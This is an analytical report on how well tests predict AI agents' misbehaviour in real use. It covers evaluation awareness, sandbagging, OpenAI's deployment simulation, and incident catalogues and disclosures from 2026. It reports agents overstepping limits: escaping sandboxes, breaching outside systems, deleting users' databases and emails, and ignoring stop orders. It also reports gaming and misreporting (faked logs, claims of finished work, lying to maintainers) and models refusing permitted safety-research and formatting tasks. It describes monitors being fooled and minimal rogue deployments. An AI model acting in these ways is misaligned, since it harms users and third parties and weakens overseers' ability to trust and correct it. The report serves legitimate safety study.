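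One of AISI's tasks was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI strengthened its systems and published the case. Four days later, it began the exercise in which Mythos 5 targeted real developers, again with internet access. AISI had therefore already seen an agent use outside services to get round a task, although that agent targeted AISI and not a stranger.

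Asking models about their conduct was a poor way to detect cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI has also argued that people may become less able to oversee models over time.

### What a rate of 1.5% means

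The newest models seem to overreach less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports attempts to leave the sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial runs, which testers design to draw out bad behaviour. This figure estimates how often the model overreaches under those conditions, not how often it tries to escape in customers' sessions. If one real run in 10,000 were as likely to provoke an attempt as these tests, the rate in real use would be 1.5 per million runs before any safeguards.

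The figure isn't an upper limit either, because a more tempting test could produce a higher one. Siren's rates for recent Claude models are at least fourteen times higher, but Siren uses sandboxes with a known weakness and counts every time a model reaches outside them.

There are better reasons for optimism than the single figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. Anthropic has also broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, the conditions that caused trouble in July. Before the release, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5's AI research capabilities, but not its alignment. Opus 5.5 behaved better than the other models in AISI's reruns of the myNetwork attack, which gives some outside support.

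A model that follows its user's wishes closely may be safer with ordinary customers because it overreaches less, but it may also be more useful to criminals. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these rates come from tests, and a model may act differently if it recognises one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of how well models can recognise tests. The researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for real work. An AI model summarised each task, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulated environment where another model played the user and made up the tools' responses. This gave them real and simulated records of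 the same kind of work. They also created tests in which a model acting as a research assistant at an AI company had a chance to sabotage safety research.

They then showed three Claude models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On ordinary tasks, two scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the third, a preview of Opus 4.5, scored 62%. But all three could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use, often citing the tests' more sensitive, higher-stakes situations. The models recognised these tests mostly because of the task, not because the environment was badly simulated.

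Models mentioned the possibility of a test less often when nobody asked them about it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, and they left it out of the comparison of paired records. These models are about a year old, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable ones to recognise tests more easily. Petrova and Burden's human raters gave their scenarios an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism, but such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what models recognise, because a model might still spot clues that people miss.

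Suspicion can bias a result in either direction. Let a be the chance that a model overreaches when it believes it is in a test, and b the chance when it believes the situation is real. If it believes it is in a test in a share w of test runs and a share v of real ones, then

rate in tests − rate in real use = (w − v)(a − b).

Normally w is larger than v. If the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, a is smaller than b and the test makes the model look safer than it is. If it is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, a is larger than b and the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. The table uses invented numbers, with w at 50% and v at 1%.

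| Model's tendency | Overreach if it believes it is in a test | Overreach if it believes the situation is real | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful when watched | 2% | 20% | 11% | about 20% |
| Reckless when nothing seems real | 20% | 2% | 11% | about 2% |

A tester who sees 11% can't tell these two models apart, although one is about nine times as dangerous in real use. Recklessness seems the likelier problem in hacking exercises, because Anthropic's models often explained away signs that their targets were real. Careful behaviour is probably the bigger problem when testers ask a model whether it would sabotage its developer, because the wrong answer is obvious.

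If a sensitive task makes a model equally suspicious in a test and in real use, then w equals v and the bias disappears. Souly and colleagues make this point about suspicion caused by the task rather than the environment. The bias is also small if a and b are close. That may have been the case for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's reruns, where evidence that the target was real made little difference to the model's behaviour.

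Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, though a model might hold back until it was confident that it wouldn't be caught. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their own projects, once when the task was only to format text describing the test scenarios. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but it is rare for the same team to see a behaviour both in testing and in real work.

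A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). Forkast reports that in one assessment, Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test. Its attempts to get a good result could therefore raise or lower its score, and a tester couldn't correct for them just by knowing that the model suspected a test.

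All this makes falling rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved far less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Opus 5.5's low rate is probably a real improvement, as AISI's reruns suggest, but it could be partly because the model is better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers can reduce this problem by building tests from real conversations, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

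## Forecasts from test data checked against real use

OpenAI has built such a test from ChatGPT conversations and compared its forecasts with what the models did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation. The paper has the most direct published evidence on whether a company can predict a model's misbehaviour from tests, though most of its results concern chat rather than agents.

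### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how a new model will behave once it replaces an old one. The researchers take five steps.

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, from which software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
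3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply against a fixed description of every listed misbehaviour. If it flags K replies out of N, the forecast is K/N, which the researchers express per 100,000 replies.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

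They simulate only one reply per conversation, because early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

This design accounts for how often triggering situations occur in real use, which is the factor that test incidents reveal least about. In a random sample of real conversations, each situation turns up about as often as it does for customers. The replays also rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

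The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or praise for extremists. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, but analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

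### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a traditional test that OpenAI builds from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of harmful content. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

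The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* highlighted the 92% figure, but it covers only those 13 large changes. For large changes across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time. When small changes in harmful content are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27.

With only thirteen cases, the 95% range for the simulation's accuracy would run from 64% to almost 100%, even if the cases were independent. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where it couldn't predict a change because no model had failed any of its prompts. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. The simulation is probably better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

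Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures each error as the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 is wrong by a factor of 1.5 if the true rate is 15 or 6.67. The median error was 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times that size. The forecast and actual rates were closely correlated across 60 forecasts (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

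A forecaster can also assume that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most to a company, but it doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

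Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but by the study's own statistical test, those forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The figures above for GPT-5.4 come from these April forecasts, which were registered after the release, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model.

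### A hit and a miss

The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
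| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast did best on lying about tools. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented a tool's output in 65 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered the same users' messages in testing, the grader flagged 198 per 100,000, or about 400 replies in a sample of 200,000. The actual rate after release was 207 per 100,000. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have predicted less than a third of that.

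The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was a steep fall, but the real rate tripled. Chance can't explain the gap, because in 200,000 replies the forecast rate amounts to three or four cases, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference had to come from the simulated setting. The setting caused most of the biggest errors. If it had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the product's, and they have since fixed the problem.

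Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at discovery. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated auditor would have found it before that model's release. The simulation could therefore detect the behaviour, but it did not accurately predict how common it would later be.

All five GPT-5.4 forecast errors larger than twofold were underestimates. That could be a coincidence, but a company shouldn't treat such a forecast as an upper limit.

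### Traditional tests and the evaluation gap

The paper's data also show that the rate of unacceptable replies on a deliberately difficult test can be far from the rate in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment, but the rate in real use was about 63 in 100,000, some 330 times lower. On non-violent crime, it passed every Challenging Prompt yet broke the rules in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies. These results support the sceptics' view that an incident rate from a hacking exercise can't be applied to customers, but they also show that a model can pass every prompt in a test and still break the rules in real use.

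Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem they call an "evaluation gap". They cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues also cite medical research by Bhimani and colleagues, in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 interactions.

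The gap can also make a system look more capable than it is. In one of their examples, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers thought they were working faster. So a test can overstate what an attacker could do with a model while understating how often the model harms ordinary users.

Bengio and colleagues drew on work from before December 2025, mostly about standard benchmarks. Deployment simulation narrows the gap between testing and real use for common faults in chat because its test cases come from real use. The warm-model experiment is consistent with this because the researchers found those errors with better-chosen tests, without waiting for customers to encounter them.

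### Checking one's own product

OpenAI supplied the conversations, models and graders for the study, and outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private. Still, the researchers gave readers some reason to trust it by registering their forecasts publicly, reporting that their main hypothesis had failed, and correcting two mistakes even though both corrections made their method look worse.

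Later evidence is more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with GPT-5.6 Sol, says the company could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. It reports a median error of 1.2 for the new version of the simulation. That figure comes from comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real traffic, so it measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it forecasts a new model.

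In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both also worked on the main study, looked for a way to let outsiders do the checking. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with private data on the same models.

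The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent private data and 2.44 with WildChat. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use forecasts like these to notice that a company's published rate is far off, but not to catch a modest understatement.

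Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the behaviours closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, than for other behaviours. Few people in 2023 gave a chatbot long jobs with tools, so the old WildChat conversations contain few of the situations in which agents go wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. Across the 11 models that both covered, their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial high-stakes situations. This suggests that models that do badly in stress tests also do badly in ordinary use. It may be weak evidence about rare and serious acts, though, because Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may drive much of Petri's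 overall score too. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, since it was an OpenAI model itself, as was the second judge they tried.

### Agents and their tools

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what their tools return, and one job may involve hundreds of tool responses. An unreleased agent with access to real systems might do the damage that the tester wants to forecast, so OpenAI has a second AI model make up the responses.

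Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with its coding agent, Codex. They gave the second model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another AI model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it was made with it, about the rate expected from guessing.

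A convincing record doesn't prove that the agent behaves as it would in real work. Some direct evidence suggests that it does, since GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the simulation at roughly the rates OpenAI saw in its employees' real use. But the original record is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, such as abandoning its task to attack a server.

OpenAI used this version to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a 3 in 0.01% of cases and never gave a 4, and OpenAI concluded that the model had a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal use. But the monitor was less reliable on unfamiliar types of misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half of the cases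 that had scored 3 still did. Human reviewers mainly read cases that scored 3 or 4, so they could have missed a new kind of serious misbehaviour.

### Rare events and new uses

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, while a billion real conversations would include about 100.

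Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky situations and then correcting for it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 risky ones and probably no failures. If the tester instead replays 100,000 risky conversations, about 100 failures should appear. Multiplying that failure rate by the share of conversations that are risky gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. This works only if the tester already knows which situations are risky and has enough records of them.

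Forecasts can also miss changes in use, because past conversations can't include things that people haven't yet tried. This had little effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but people probably used successive GPT-5 models in similar ways. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Many rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain some of this.

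### Could the method have forecast the 2026 cyber incidents?

The chat version could not have forecast an attack on an outside system. None of its 20 behaviours is an attack of that kind, and its sample leaves out Codex, business accounts and the API that other companies use to build their own agents.

A sample of customers' or employees' conversations would have missed these incidents because it doesn't include cyber evaluations, where they happened. Rarity wouldn't have been the obstacle, since agents overreached far more often than once in 200,000 runs, both in AISI's exercise and in the evaluations that Anthropic searched in July.

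OpenAI could have replayed its own evaluation records instead. By early July it had records of agents attacking Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. If it had restarted those runs with its newest prototype from the point just before the attack, it would probably have learned that the prototype would do the same. Anthropic and AISI ran useful replays like this after their own incidents. But for OpenAI to run one beforehand, someone would first have had to see the earlier attacks as worth forecasting.

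Such a replay would still have missed much of what made the July attack serious. A simulated service has only known or invented flaws, so the test couldn't have shown that agents would find a new one in the real service. The replay would also have tested one agent at a time, whereas in July hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading one another's messages.

The findings OpenAI did publish before the break-in were partly right. Its GPT-5.6 system card, dated two days earlier, reported that Sol went beyond its user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one example, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on them.

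The company also reported that Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The break-in doesn't clearly contradict this, because the prototype carried out most of the attack and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. But a reader of the system card would have expected Sol to delete the wrong machine sometimes, and hardly to join an attack on another company.

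## Observed misbehaviour by agents in real use

Released agents have deleted things their users wanted to keep, much as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest. Excluding deliberate attacks by people, no well-known case from customers' use is nearly as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the misbehaviour that the press calls "real-world" happened inside AI companies during training or testing, so it matters where each case arose.

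### Two accidents with released agents

In April 2026 Cursor, a commercial coding agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the founder, described the accident on X. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave much wider control over the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production data and the recent backups, and the agent deleted both within nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

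Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a milder accident in February with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing without approval. This had worked for weeks on a small trial inbox. On the real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and ignored messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end the process. Yue said that the real inbox was too large for the agent's working record, and that the summary that replaced the record left out the instruction to wait for approval.

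The result from the small trial inbox didn't carry over to the real one because the real inbox was much bigger. Yue made this mistake despite being an expert in this kind of failure, so ordinary customers will presumably make it too.

The PocketOS case resembles Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs. Both agents met an obstacle, had access to a way around it, and acted as if access meant permission, but nobody had told the PocketOS agent to hack anything. The case counts against the sceptics' claim that customers seldom create the conditions that trigger misbehaviour. It also shows a limit of production safeguards. A cyber classifier would probably have allowed the command, because deleting a volume with a valid token looks like normal administration.

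Still, both accidents involved a much milder kind of misbehaviour than the worst test incidents. The agents damaged their own users' data, not a stranger's, within seconds or minutes. Neither agent is known to have invented an identity or tried to get round a monitor. OpenAI's agents misbehaved most seriously after working for days on tasks they couldn't solve, and few customers would pay for runs like that.

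### Incidents that users posted online

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to collect such cases systematically. It analysed 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents that it called scheming-related. Scheming usually means that an AI secretly pursues aims its user or developer doesn't share, but the think tank used the word more broadly. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) notes that AISI funded the study and that the cases include AIs ignoring instructions, evading safeguards, and deleting emails and files without authorisation.

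Users posted the transcripts, so nearly all of the incidents presumably involved released products. The study is therefore good evidence for the weakest kind of prediction, that a behaviour seen in tests will also occur outside them. In one case that Common Dreams describes, a user wanted a YouTube video transcribed, and Google's Gemini refused because of copyright restrictions. Anthropic's Claude Code got Gemini to do it by pretending that the user had a hearing impairment. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 similarly lied to a software maintainer to finish its task. Claude Code's lie was far less harmful, and the user may well have been pleased with the result. Other users reported agents that pretended to have finished tasks.

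The study's most quoted finding is that the monthly number of incidents rose 4.9 times from the first month to the last. It's tempting to read this as agents becoming five times worse, but the number of incidents that people post is a product of three things:

posted incidents = N × r × d

The number of incidents posted online equals the number of sessions with agents, multiplied by the share in which the agent misbehaves and the share of those cases that a user notices and posts. If sessions doubled over the period and the share posted rose by half, the rate of misbehaviour would need to rise only about 1.6 times to produce the roughly fivefold rise in posts. If sessions doubled and the share posted rose two and a half times, the rate of misbehaviour wouldn't have risen at all. Sessions and the share posted probably did both rise, because agents were spreading quickly and stories about misbehaving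 agents were popular. A fivefold rise may still matter to the public, since the harm depends on the number of incidents and not on the rate. But part of the rise may only reflect people posting more often.

Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist for Sify, argues that the study's language is "doing the heavy lifting instead of its data", though he grants some truth in the findings. The criticism of the word "scheming" seems fair for many of the cases. An agent that loses an instruction and deletes a file isn't secretly pursuing anything, although the user still loses the file.

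We can't get a rate of misbehaviour by dividing 698 by 183,420 (0.38%), because the sessions people share are not a random sample. People share the funny and alarming ones, and the failures they never noticed are missing.

A fixed set of sessions avoids some of these problems. Researchers used AI judges to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 records of coding agents at work, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from their own organisation. They found severe cases of an agent weakening a monitoring or review process without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8%. The overselling rate is about a ninth of the rate at which METR found cheating among apparent successes on its longest tasks. The two measures differ, but a lower rate in everyday use would be expected if most everyday tasks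 are easier. The SWE-chat figures depend on what the judges counted as severe, and the users who contributed to a public dataset may not be typical.

### METR's catalogue and its assessment of four companies

METR's catalogue of agent incidents has far fewer cases than the X study but gives more detail on most of them. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each for overreach and for deception, meaning steps to avoid detection or hide what the agent had done. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

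Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if it had been applied.

This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that had successfully erased its logs would be much less likely to end up in a catalogue. The 44 also don't include the July incidents, in which OpenAI's agents faked some of their logged commands and results, though only in small trials.

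The incidents came from three places:

| Source | Incidents | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | Tests |
| Public documents | 24 | Mostly real use, METR believes |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 | Not stated |

Of the 24 publicly reported cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company usually publishes a system card when it announces a model, so the "real use" in those 21 cases was probably mostly by Anthropic's own staff rather than the public. The catalogue is therefore better evidence about internal deployment than about use by customers. METR left out evaluations designed to draw out bad behaviour, so even in the cases from its own tests, nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave. This helps answer one of the sceptics' objections.

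We can't use the catalogue to compare companies or to calculate a rate. Anthropic's models dominate the public cases, but that could easily be because Anthropic publishes more detail. METR's own 18 cases were the ones it found most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. The scoring is a further weakness because METR used Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each tier, and seven of those incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card.

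METR compiled the catalogue for a wider assessment in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

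The assessment found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July break-in fits this pattern quite well, since the agents went to extraordinary lengths but, as far as anyone can tell, did so to pass a test.

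METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". It published this forecast in May, and by July hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack. The forecast was therefore right about the direction of change inside AI companies. It did not cover customers, who seldom give agents that much computing power or run that many together.

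A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Reading that reasoning is a safeguard only as long as models continue to reason in writing that people can understand.

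Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access and built new evaluations based on those failures. The earlier evaluations had understated the danger to staff, although poor test results may also exaggerate the danger to customers.

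### The disclosures of September 2026

In September the public learned of many more incidents, mostly involving OpenAI's agents. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

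OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it then described the break-in as part of a wider problem of models turning to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company reviewed its agents' activity during training and evaluation and found that they had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials, injected commands into other people's systems and left what OpenAI calls "agent spam" on outside websites.

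On 25 September, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported 53 instances in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links weren't publicly listed, and OpenAI has had most of the images taken down.

Agents in the research environment, not ChatGPT, sent out the users' images, so ChatGPT's safeguards couldn't have prevented it. The images were in OpenAI's training material because the users had not opted out of letting the company train on their data. Sceptics ask whether customers' agents will behave like the ones in tests, but these customers were harmed by agents they never used. An incident in testing can therefore harm the public directly, even if it doesn't predict how agents in public use will behave.

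| Disclosure | Where the behaviour arose | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 53 instances of leaked user images | Training and evaluation at OpenAI | Private images online at unlisted links |
| Posts on the German wiki | Probably training or evaluation | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| Breach of an Australian government website | Not established in public; probably training or evaluation | Unauthorised access |
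| Attempts to hack other sites, including US government ones | Not established in public; probably training or evaluation | Little known |
| "Tens of thousands" of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both internal testing and real use | Mostly no known harm |

The entries marked "probably" rest on OpenAI's description of its review of research and evaluation runs. The Australian case matters most of these, because a breach by a customer's agent would be the clearest public counterpart to the July attack. Transluce, a research organisation, says it uncovered details of that breach. Its researcher Conrad Stosz told Axios that a business customer's agent could plausibly reveal sensitive information too. That worry is reasonable, but he was describing a possibility rather than a known case.

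Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, also relayed a report that the agents had created nearly a million links that encoded bits of information. These links might have come from a handful of runs, so the number of incidents again depends heavily on whether one counts links or runs.

The largest number was published a day later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As of mid-September, according to a source cited by Reuters, OpenAI had found about two dozen. A change in its agents' behaviour over ten days can't explain a thousandfold difference. The higher figure covers two companies, counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and includes some incidents from exercises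 in which testers were trying to make the model misbehave.

Deliberate tests alone could account for a large share of the reported incidents. Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial runs, in tasks it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, about 1.3 million such runs would produce 20,000 incidents, and Axios' sources said companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The same sources said some of the incidents happened in the real world, but we don't know how many, so we can't use the total as evidence about released products.

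OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so it apparently took its findings seriously. Some people at the company still regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expect later disclosures to be less severe. OpenAI still calls that attack the worst it has identified, so they have been right about severity so far. But the company has notified dozens of third parties, which suggests the attack was not a one-off.

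### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers. METR had reviewed Anthropic's estimate by October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as METR's best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples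 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. Agents' record of causing little harm is a decent guide to slightly more capable successors if the agents are well behaved, but it could stop being a guide quite suddenly if they just aren't yet good enough at causing harm. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

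Anthropic also argued in its August report that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. This fits the incidents so far, the worst of which happened inside AI companies. Anthropic's argument supports part of the sceptical case, but only for catastrophes, because an accident like the one at PocketOS is far too small to affect a rating of catastrophic risk.

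The report also includes Anthropic's disclosure that one of its chemical and biological classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Different filters matter for hacking, but anyone who argues that a released product's filters would have stopped an incident is assuming that those filters work, and the company itself may not know when they don't.

### What observation can show, and its blind spots

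We know from observation that released agents sometimes overreach and mislead people, even when nobody asks them to and their usual safeguards are on. Agents inside AI companies have done worse things than any that customers' agents are known to have done. We don't yet know how often a customer's agent does something serious.

The main obstacle to estimating how often agents misbehave in real use is that the total number of sessions behind the reported incidents is usually unknown. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of the few large searches of known size, a scan of 481 million transcripts in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found only four incidents, but it mainly covered tests and training, so this is little evidence of how often such incidents occur in customers' sessions. Searching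 those sessions in the same way would be harder, partly because many contain private or confidential data.

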